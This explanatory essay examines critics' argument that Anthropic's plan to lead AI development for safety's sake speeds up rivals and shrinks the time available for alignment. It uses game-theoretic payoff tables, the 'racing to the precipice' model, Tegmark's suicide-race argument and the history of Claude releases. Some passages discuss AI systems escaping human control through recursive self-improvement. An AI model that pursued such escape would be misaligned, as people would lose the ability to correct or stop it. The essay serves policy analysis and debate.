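# Critics who say racing for a safety lead in AI is self-defeating

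## The plan to stay ahead for safety's sake, and the objection to it

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems also warn that such systems could do catastrophic harm. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the best-known example. Its leaders argue, roughly, that somebody is going to build very powerful AI, so it is better for a careful developer to be among the first and have time to make the technology safe. Critics, many of whom share Anthropic's fears, reply that this competition makes every developer move faster and uses up the time the careful developer hoped to gain.

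A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Alignment means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers, or humanity, intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. A developer's lead is how long a rival would need to match the developer's current capability. A developer is in a safety-motivated race when it competes to be first because it expects to be more careful than whoever would otherwise be first.

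### The plan, step by step

The plan rests on the forecast that powerful AI will arrive whatever any single company does, because too many firms and states want it. It also assumes that some developers are more careful than others and that the difference matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a throw of dice. On this view, the danger depends on how developers train and test a system, how they guard it against misuse, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, a careful developer does more good by leading the field than by staying out of it.

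Being at the frontier of AI should bring influence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, says that commercial success lets the company do frontier research and gives it more influence on policy and industry norms.

A lead should also give the careful developer time. If it is nine months ahead when its models approach the point of danger, it can stop improving them and put its staff on alignment for most of those nine months before anyone overtakes it, which is known as burning the lead. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists the idea behind this among the arguments she had heard against slowing AI down: safety work may go best just before the dangerous system exists, so perhaps one should get as close to it as possible and then stop.

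Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the historical statement of the strategy, and it justifies the strategy more by access to models than by time. The company argued that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and that progress would have to come from experiments on large models. The worst problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

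Anthropic acknowledged the drawback in the same document. It wrote that safety research must not hasten dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. As signs of restraint, it said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research and that it had chosen to use the first Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before offering it to the public. It also said that if alignment proved essentially unsolvable, it would gather the evidence, sound the alarm, and help direct the world's institutions towards preventing the development of dangerous AI.

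Much of the later dispute already appeared in the comments when Anthropic posted the document on the forum LessWrong. An Anthropic employee said that opinion inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread across the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases, and that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic case would be terrifying. Another commenter thought a third was a lot of probability to be accelerating towards.

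The argument from access doesn't require a company to be first, since a company in second place can still study frontier models. The argument from time requires a lead, because if a company in second place stops, the leader carries on. The same commenter had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay near the lead but not take it, so as not to intensify the race. In 2026 Askell and colleagues described the strategy as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others.

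### The objection

The critics' case is a chain of four claims:

1. When a careful company competes at the front, its rivals work faster than they otherwise would.
2. As a result, somebody's models reach the dangerous level sooner.
3. The lead that the careful company holds at that moment is small.
4. The company may not spend even that lead on safety, since stopping puts its customers, its investors and its position at risk.

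Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Rivals might release products sooner without reaching the dangerous level of capability any sooner, for instance if chip supply limits progress. A company might speed up the whole field and still hold a long lead. The two sides are closer on the first claim than their tone suggests, since Amodei grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and calls this a real tension in Anthropic's strategy. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern presses the last claim against those who want the United States to beat China, asking what they would do after arriving a year or two ahead and arguing that a winner who merely stands by while the others catch up has gained nothing.

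A little arithmetic shows how the claims combine. Let *c* be the number of months by which the company's entry brings the danger point forward. Let *L* be its lead in months when it gets there, and *s* the share of that lead it spends on alignment. Let *w* be the worth of one month of alignment work on nearly dangerous models, counted in ordinary months of earlier work. Judged on time alone, the plan pays if

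*w* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's entry into the race brings advanced AI twelve months sooner, and the company uses half of its six-month lead for alignment work. The world loses twelve early months of preparation and gains three late ones, so the plan breaks even only if a late month is worth four early ones.

Defenders have grounds for thinking *w* is large. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. But a large *w* helps the plan only if the months lost to racing are early ones. If racing shortens the last stretch before the danger point, the months on both sides of the inequality are equally valuable and *w* drops out.

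The calculation also omits the company's influence on rules and what its researchers learn. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, written by an outsider who was considering applying for a job there, includes both. Its condition is that even if Anthropic brings very capable AI forward by months or years, it must bring a solution to alignment forward by more. The argument has lasted so long partly because nobody can observe either date, or what the dates would have been without Anthropic.

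### The critics in order of appearance

In December 2022 Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly, and that even in simple game models it is unclear whether racing helps. In 2023 Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns for a coordinated pause, in which developers or states stop together under agreed terms. In October 2024 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, attacked the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies seeks a clear advantage in powerful AI. He argued in *The Hopium Wars* that the strategy works against American security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public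 Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the announcement set off a surge of public attention.

### What "self-defeating" means

Critics who call the plan self-defeating mean that it fails at its own aim. Anthropic wants enough alignment work done before dangerous systems exist. The critics claim that by competing at the front, Anthropic leaves the world with less of that work, or less time for it, than it would otherwise have had. Tegmark makes the same kind of argument about states, judging the entente by the national security it is supposed to protect.

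The objection does not depend on anyone's motives, because a person can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still work for a strategy that makes that outcome more likely. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Newport quotes the exchange in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

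Critics bring three other charges against Anthropic, and all of them are easy to confuse with this one.

Some critics charge that Anthropic does not mean what it says about safety. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that the company put concealed non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements. These charges are relevant to only one part of the objection, the estimate of *s*. Doubts about the company's honesty lower that estimate, because a company that did not care about safety would be unlikely to give up its lead for it, but they have no bearing on whether its rivals sped up.

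Recklessness concerns the risk a developer imposes on other people. Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", a phrase Huamani (2026) used as a headline. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American organisation, calls it evil in *Anthropic delenda est* for anyone to try to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without scientific consensus that it is safe and without the public's consent. Her judgement would stand even if Anthropic's participation made catastrophe somewhat less likely.

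The objection about undue power concerns who decides. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, and agrees that commercial racing makes the dangers worse. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company proposing the pace is the one winning. This objection is in tension with the claim that racing for safety is self-defeating. It is strongest if the plan works, because a careful company would then have the long lead that Karpf opposes.

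### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long. The signatories say Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, could "concentrate power and escape human control", yet "races to build it first". They also say the company courts investors, employees and the public with "safety branding", has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for rules that serve itself. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call for the rejection of its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

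The signatories criticise Anthropic over insincerity, recklessness and power. Their words about racing come close to the claim of self-defeat, but they never say that Anthropic's racing speeds up its rivals or leaves less time for alignment. In a preamble, the organisers accept that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and single the company out for presenting itself as the safe one. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports fuller charges from the Center along the same lines: Anthropic pitches recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy (its published rules tying safeguards to the capabilities of its models), and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

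This helps explain who could sign. The list includes Tegmark, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Meindertsma, Elmore and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI. It also includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and three Fields medallists, Peter Scholze, James Maynard and David Mumford. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, told the press that the signatories disagree on almost everything except the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November, and *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000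 by 24 November. Those numbers measure distrust of Anthropic, but they are poor evidence of how many people think a safety-motivated race defeats itself, since an accelerationist has no reason to object to the speed.

### Two camps, according to one of them

In a later post on LessWrong, Tegmark divided people who identify with AI safety into two camps. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely. Its members believe that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and that their own company or country had better build it first. Camp B opposes racing at all, because its members believe the result would be uncontrollable, tyrannical or lethal. Tegmark used two public statements to distinguish the camps. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 warning about extinction, but none of the heads of American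 frontier companies accepted his invitation to sign a 2025 statement against superintelligence. He added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding safety standards like those for medicines.

People this scheme places in Camp A may well reject the label. Anthropic's "race to the top" is its effort to raise safety standards across the industry by example, and Amodei denies that it means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also proposes legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, whereas Tegmark describes Camp A as content with self-regulation. Yet in the same essay Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is very nearly Camp A's argument as Tegmark describes it. Views in the opposing camp vary too. Grace wrote in 2022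 that she had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, only that the first guess should be a strong "probably".

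## When racing pays and when it does not

A developer that could win a race towards dangerous AI still has to decide whether the race is worth entering. Grace analyses that decision using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Her essay describes three games, each with two players, who could be companies or countries. Each player starts with ten units of wealth and decides whether to spend one unit on building or to abstain. In the tables, player A's result comes first and player B's second.

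### Grace's three games

In the arms race, anyone who builds alone takes everything the other player has.

| Arms race | B builds | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| A abstains | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

If B builds, A loses 1 by building too and 10 by abstaining. If B abstains, A gains 9 by building and nothing by abstaining. So A should build whatever B does, and B should reason the same way. Both end up at −1, although both would have preferred 0. (This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of individually sensible choices that leave everybody worse off.)

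The suicide race keeps the cost of building, but now if anyone builds, both players lose all ten units.

| Suicide race | B builds | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −11, −11 | −11, −10 |
| A abstains | −10, −11 | 0, 0 |

Here A should abstain whatever B does. Even if B is certain to build, A loses 10 by abstaining and 11 by building too. Grace concludes that anyone who regards powerful misaligned AI as near-certain death has no reason to race just because others are building it.

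Few people are that pessimistic, as she says, so in her last game there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything if anyone builds. If that doesn't happen, the players get the arms-race results.

| 50% chance of doom | B builds | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| A abstains | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

A lone builder loses 1 by building, then has an even chance of losing or gaining 10, for an average of −1. The abstainer loses 10 either way, to the disaster or to the rival. Two builders each lose 1 and have an even chance of losing 10 more, for an average of −6. Each side should now copy the other. If both abstain, neither gains by building alone, so promises and inspections can keep them abstaining much more easily than in the arms race. But if both are building, neither gains by stopping alone. Grace recommends abstaining while talking to the opponent, and grants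 that abstaining may make no sense against an opponent who is racing by mistake.

### Other chances of doom

The same payoffs can be used for any chance of doom *p*, though the arithmetic from here on is not Grace's. A side that builds alone gets 9 − 20*p*. If both build, each gets −1 − 10*p*. A side that abstains while the other builds gets −10, whatever the value of *p*.

| Chance of doom | Best choice |
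|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | Copy the rival |
| Above 0.9 | Abstain, whatever the rival does |

In the middle range, a player has to guess what the rival will do. Let *q* be the chance that the rival builds. At *p* = 0.5, building yields −1 − 5*q* on average and abstaining yields −10*q*, so building is better when *q* is above 0.2. This counts against the critics. A player who thinks AI has an even chance of killing everyone should still race if there is a one in four chance that the rival is racing, and hardly anyone thinks the chance that other AI companies are building is that low. But the threshold rises with the danger, to 0.5 when *p* is 0.6 and 0.8 when *p* is 0.75.

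Grace warns that she made these parameters up, including the assumption that human extinction is only ten times as bad as the research costs of building powerful AI. A more realistic cost would be tiny compared with extinction, which also strengthens the case for racing. As the cost approaches zero, the lower boundary rises only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.5, but the upper one rises from 0.9 towards 1. A player who is sure that the rival will build should then build too at almost any level of risk.

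### How bad is losing?

That result depends on the tables' assumption that losing to a rival is exactly as bad as extinction, a loss of 10 in either case. An abstainer facing a builder already loses as much as it would from extinction, so joining in adds almost nothing to its loss.

Suppose instead that losing to a rival who keeps control of its AI costs *L* (here a loss, not the lead in months). Abstaining against a builder then yields −10*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and building against one pays only when

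(1 − *p*)*L* > 1.

At a 50% chance of doom, racing makes sense only if losing is more than a fifth as bad as extinction. At 80%, losing has to be more than half as bad. Both players lose everything if doom occurs, whoever wins the race, so the harm of losing counts only in the futures where somebody keeps control.

Grace recounts arguing about the size of *L* with friends. She suggested that any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal would have a similar shot at a good future, so a foreign victory might not be so terrible. Her friends answered that the other side might be more foolish and use its power to permanently lock in a half-considered version of its values. Amodei gives the most alarming estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He fears a global totalitarian dictatorship that could be permanent, because each generation of AI helps build the next and the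 leader's advantage may keep growing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models turns into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

Between American companies *L* looks much smaller. Few people at Anthropic would call a well-controlled OpenAI system a fifth as bad as extinction. A company's reason for racing has to be mainly that its rival would be more likely to lose control, and Grace's games leave this out, since *p* is the same whoever builds. Let *p*₁ be the chance of doom if only the rival builds and *p*₂ the chance if both do. Joining then pays when

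(1 − *p*₁)*L* > 1 + 10(*p*₂ − *p*₁).

If the rival alone carries a 50% risk and *L* is 4, joining the race is no longer worthwhile once it adds ten percentage points to the danger. If a careful company's presence instead lowers the danger by more than ten points, joining is worthwhile even when *L* is zero. Anthropic's leaders and the critics disagree about whether the company's presence raises or lowers the danger.

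### Spending effort on safety instead

Real developers also choose how to divide their effort between safety and capabilities. Grace modeled this choice in a spreadsheet with two players. A player's chance of finishing first rises along an S-shaped curve as it does more capabilities work relative to its rival. Its AI benefits from its own safety work plus a fraction of the rival's. In a second version, the players choose only their speed, and the amount of alignment work is a fixed input.

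In one example she models, the best choice is to put everything into safety, even though the conditions sound like a clear case for racing. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with something mediocre. The rival puts everything into capabilities and is less trustworthy, with a 5% chance of spoiling the outcome even if its AI is aligned. Moving from no safety work to full safety work cuts one's own chance of winning from 50% to zero. Half of one's safety work reaches the rival.

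A rough reconstruction shows why. If a wonderful future counts as 1 and everything else as about 0, AI built with no safety work scores about 0.86 whoever builds it, so a player who only races gets 0.86. With full safety work, the rival's AI would score about 0.95. A player who works only on safety guarantees that the rival wins, but gets the rival's AI halfway to full safety. That gives about 0.9, so the player does better by making the rival's AI safer than by trying to win.

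The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the safety work reaches the rival. If none of it did, pure safety work would score 0.86 again, and a mixture would beat both extremes. Defenders of Anthropic can also object that the model assumes a developer can do first-rate safety work without a frontier model, which is impossible according to the argument from access. But part of their case implies that safety work spreads easily between companies. In November 2026 Amodei described a mechanism by which other companies adopt safety techniques once somebody publishes them. The better this mechanism works, the less it matters who finishes first. Grace concludes that her models "probably aren't very good" but show that the right speed is sensitive to many uncertain numbers.

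### When the race itself sets the risk

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition creates danger when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes how a firm that cuts safety to improve its chances encourages its competitors to do the same.

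The model also includes "enmity", *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *x*, the runner-up can either accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*x* to it, or win by dropping its own safety to just under *x* − Δ. It accepts defeat only if *x* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses safety of Δ/*e*, or full safety if that ratio is above 1. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% at maximum enmity and 50% at an enmity of 0.4.

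This supports both sides of the dispute. A longer lead makes the winner safer, as people who want to stay ahead argue. But a close race is dangerous even when the front-runner would like to be careful, and any given lead provides less safety when the teams are hostile to each other. *Racing to the precipice* reports in its abstract that extra teams can also increase the danger and that, surprisingly, so does better information about one another. A team that does not know how close its rivals are cannot cut its precautions to exactly the level that winning requires. The model has a big gap for this dispute, because all its teams have the same preferences and so none represents a careful company that would keep its precautions and lose.

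People behave somewhat as such models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their position in the race and their rivals' behaviour shaped their choices. Once the researchers accounted for those factors, participants' measured appetite for risk did not significantly predict what they chose. Unsafe choices persisted even when participants themselves bore substantial risk. An idealised game is weak evidence of what a company with engineers, lawyers and regulators would do, but the results do count against the idea that a cautious temperament is enough to keep a developer cautious when it is behind.

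### The entente strategy and Tegmark's reply

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei applied the case for a lead to states. He found AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and wanted democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. His best guess at how to achieve this was the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up competing and accepting the same bargain. At best, Amodei wrote, the result could be an "eternal 1991", with democracies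 holding a lasting advantage.

Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* that this is a suicide race. His argument runs as follows:

1. "Scaling quickly" means racing to build AGI, AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people.
2. If the West races, China almost certainly will too.
3. Both sides will then cut corners on safety to try to win.
4. AGI is closer than any method of controlling it, so it will arrive first.
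5. Whoever builds it loses control, and both sides lose everything.

The argument depends mainly on its fourth step. If that step is true, the entente fails even if China never responds, because an unopposed American victory would still produce a machine that nobody can control. If it is false, China's response and the cut corners still make the race more dangerous, but the winner may come out ahead, which makes the game closer to an arms race.

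Tegmark defends this step by arguing that alignment has proved harder than many researchers expected, and that most work under that name trains models not to say bad things when it should train them not to want bad things. He thinks the first AGI will probably be a language model combined with memory, tools and other programs, and that research on controlling such hybrids is primitive. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish an actual plan. A commenter called Noosphere89 sketched one, and Tegmark replied that it had no proofs and no numerical bounds on risk, which regulators demand of aircraft and nuclear reactors. Another commenter pointed to several plans others had already sketched.

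Amodei rejects the fourth step. In January 2026 he denied that misalignment is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles", while calling it a real risk. Noosphere89 put Amodei's estimate of doom at 5% to 25%. Even at 25%, building is the best choice under Grace's payoffs, whatever the rival does. Tegmark thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will solve control in time, which puts him near or above the 90% at which abstaining is the best choice whatever the rival does. This difference could lead the two men to give opposite advice even if they agreed on every other number in the game.

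By September 2026 Amodei had moved somewhat closer to Tegmark's view on timing. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, if unchecked, this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He now wanted slower progress so that safety work could keep up, but without giving up the American lead.

### Dictatorship against loss of control

Noosphere89 also raised the best objection to Tegmark's argument, that lasting authoritarian rule may be more likely than loss of control. The commenter guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone who believed that could accept a good deal of extinction risk to avoid a Chinese victory.

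Tegmark answered that building AGI would still be "crazy" for either side without a convincing plan for keeping control. He said both could keep developing powerful AI that they do control, and today's nuclear deterrence would leave neither with an incentive to try to conquer the other. He had not yet heard a version of the "but China!" argument that made sense if the race is a suicide race. He also said China's leaders seemed more worried about extinction than Western ones, though the commenter thought the evidence for that was rather weak.

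Another participant pointed out that the chance of permanent authoritarianism is the chance that people keep control of AI, multiplied by the chance of authoritarianism if they do. So both sides might agree that a controlled AI would probably serve a dictator, and disagree only about whether people will keep control. The inequality above has the same structure, with 1 − *p* as the chance of control and *L* as the harm of losing.

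Tegmark's answer works best if China also refuses to build. When a commenter asked what America should do if China were clearly determined to race, he replied that neither country needs a treaty to hold back, because a government that built uncontrollable AI would lose power. That is correct for a government that believes the danger is extreme. But each side acts on its own estimate of *p*, and a government that puts it at 10% will see an arms race and build. A rival that puts *p* at 50% then knows the other side will build, and should build too. Amodei thinks deterrence may not protect a country either, since powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable early-warning systems.

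### The dispute over China since 2024

In an interview with ChinaTalk, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that it could build near-frontier models, Amodei said that worrying about races and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed". He was particularly worried about the United States and China being evenly matched. The model by Armstrong and his colleagues supports this worry, since a small gap between competitors (Δ) leads to little safety. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies use chip controls to slow autocracies by a few years and "spend" the resulting buffer on building more carefully. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid wasting the advantage they already have in computing power.

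This version of the entente relies less on scaling quickly and more on holding China back, so it avoids part of Tegmark's objection, but not the part about provocation. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, first published in the magazine Current Affairs, faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then arms itself. Chip controls lengthen the lead (Δ) but may also raise the enmity (*e*). If they double both, Δ/*e* stays the same and the winner is no safer than before.

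In September, Amodei called for slower AI progress and asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China and crack down on smuggling. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But hostile words are weak evidence that China is building any faster, and the same month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would encourage secrecy and make cooperation on essential safety research much harder. It also suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

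Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the specific safety regulations campaigners were requesting would change the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. If that is right, a state has little to gain by skipping them, and the third step of Tegmark's argument is weaker than it looks. But a slowdown of years would have a far larger effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that its proposed treaty would give up the American lead, on the grounds that racing is more dangerous.

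Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, comes closest to the copying strategy in Grace's coin-toss game. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is far shorter than that. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if talks failed and China's leaders seemed set on superintelligence regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Pausing first uses up some of the lead, so the plan works only if the United States is far enough ahead to detect that China is racing and restart in time.

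## How a careful competitor may speed up the race and shrink its own lead

Racing can lengthen a company's lead and still leave less time for safety work. A company that holds back may have some lead anyway when AI becomes dangerous, so the benefit of racing is only the months it adds to that lead. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| | Months until danger | Months of lead to spend then | Total months for safety work |
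|---|---|---|---|
| The company holds back | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| The company races | 30 | 3 | 33 |

In this case, racing gains two late months but loses six early ones, so it helps only if a late month is worth more than three early ones.

### Early months and late months

A month near the danger point could well be worth that much. Models at that stage give researchers dangerous behaviour to study, and may be able to do much of the alignment research themselves. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI this way nebulous, and even with them he does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

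Early months are better for anything that depends on the pace of people, such as negotiating a treaty, because faster research at the end does little to speed it up. Grace points out that one extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, so only a tiny fraction of that time has to be useful. Relations between countries may improve during it. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did in February 2020, and people who become convinced of the danger might then allow more years.

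Grace also collected arguments that fast progress is itself safer:

- If developers build each thing as soon as they can, progress is smoother. Nobody can suddenly shoot ahead, and people have a better idea of what their systems can do.
- A limited slowdown is best saved for the end, which is the idea behind burning the lead.
- If some resource, such as money for hardware, grows at a fixed rate, a push now means slower progress later. Dangerous AI arrives on the same date, but the world spends longer with models that are informative and not yet catastrophic.

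She adds two arguments for working on capabilities: it prepares researchers for safety work, and it may put a careful person in the room where AI gets built. She finds all of these arguments plausible but also plausibly wrong, and knows of no decisive analysis of any. She is particularly sceptical of the last one, because if superhuman systems will not have acceptable values, the feelings of whoever turns them on matter very little. Still, she would "pay a lot to be in the room to try".

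The first argument is awkward for a company that wants a long lead, because it is about the danger of one party shooting ahead. The third holds only if the budget is fixed, and spending on AI has been far from fixed. In November 2026 Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. If competition draws in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, a push now won't necessarily slow progress later.

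A comment on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* gives a reason why the harms and benefits may rise and fall together. If language models turn out not to lead to AGI, Anthropic's safety research on them is less useful, but speeding up their development has also done less harm.

### Releases that rivals have to match

The most direct way to hurry a rival is to release a better product. On three occasions, Anthropic either held back a strong model or released one.

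When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic had kept the first Claude for research for about half a year. No release by Anthropic contributed to the rush of investment and imitation that followed. Anthropic then began offering Claude to others, explaining that the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. An anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, urged the company to hold back, but its writer later deleted most of it after a commenter replied that people at Anthropic were surely already thinking about this. ChatGPT is good evidence that one release can set off a race, but the episode also suggests that one company's restraint lasts only until someone else releases something similar.

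In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on several benchmarks. Some people in AI safety accused the company of breaking a promise not to push the frontier. *Core views on AI safety* does not contain that promise, and its closest statement is an aim to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. The other evidence is people's recollections, including the employee's remark about staying near the lead without taking it. Some people also reported second-hand that Amodei had told Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, that he was committed to avoiding any meaningful lead, while telling other investors that he hoped to gain an insurmountable one. One participant in the argument saw no direct contradiction, since a company can keep its best model private and still be too far ahead to catch.

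It is even harder to tell whether Claude 3 made anyone hurry. A defender argued at the time that Claude 3 did not speed up the race much, because it was only slightly better than a year-old model on selected metrics. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-4o, two months later, but it must have started work on GPT-4o before Claude 3 came out, so Claude 3 could at most have changed the release date.

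In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the restricted model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. That figure doesn't measure Anthropic's lead, because a rival can be ahead of trend too. The restriction gave the selected organisations two months to secure their software, during which rivals had no public product to match. But rivals knew such a model was possible, and that may have been enough to make them work faster.

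### Money, people and copied outputs

A careful company may also attract money and people that would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. The sums are enormous, but their effect on the race depends on how much of the money would have gone to OpenAI or Google anyway. One of Anthropic's early safety-minded investors later wrote that the company could have raised the same amount from others just as easily. If so, safety-minded investors made little difference to Anthropic's funding, though the company itself may still have increased the total invested in frontier AI.

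For talent, there is at least one clear case of an interest in safety leading someone into capabilities work. Shaya Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic's altruistic premise was much of what drew him to the company, where he did research on training models to operate computers. Amodei writes that many of the people Anthropic hired joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Without that reputation, some of them would presumably have gone to a rival, and others might never have worked on frontier models.

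Rivals can also learn from a released model by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up China's progress in this way. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a problem, since it has asked policymakers to disrupt Chinese laboratories' efforts to distil America's best models. Distillation mainly helps followers catch up, so it reduces the lead more than it brings the danger point closer. Selling a frontier model therefore works against a company that wants a long lead, because any customer could supply its competitors with training data. Without Claude, however, Chinese laboratories could have distilled OpenAI's models, so they would have lost only the difference between what they could learn from each.

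### The push to automate AI research

Zarkesh's most serious charge about speed is that Anthropic has pressured OpenAI and Google to focus single-mindedly on recursive self-improvement. If AI systems do the research, speeding up progress today may also speed it up in every later generation.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports complaints about Anthropic by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Among other things, Calvin complains that the company has an in-house chip team and compute deals worth $500 billion, that it spends heavily on accelerating AI research, and that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. That may answer a charge of hypocrisy, but the critics' complaint is that ordinary business at the frontier makes rivals hurry.

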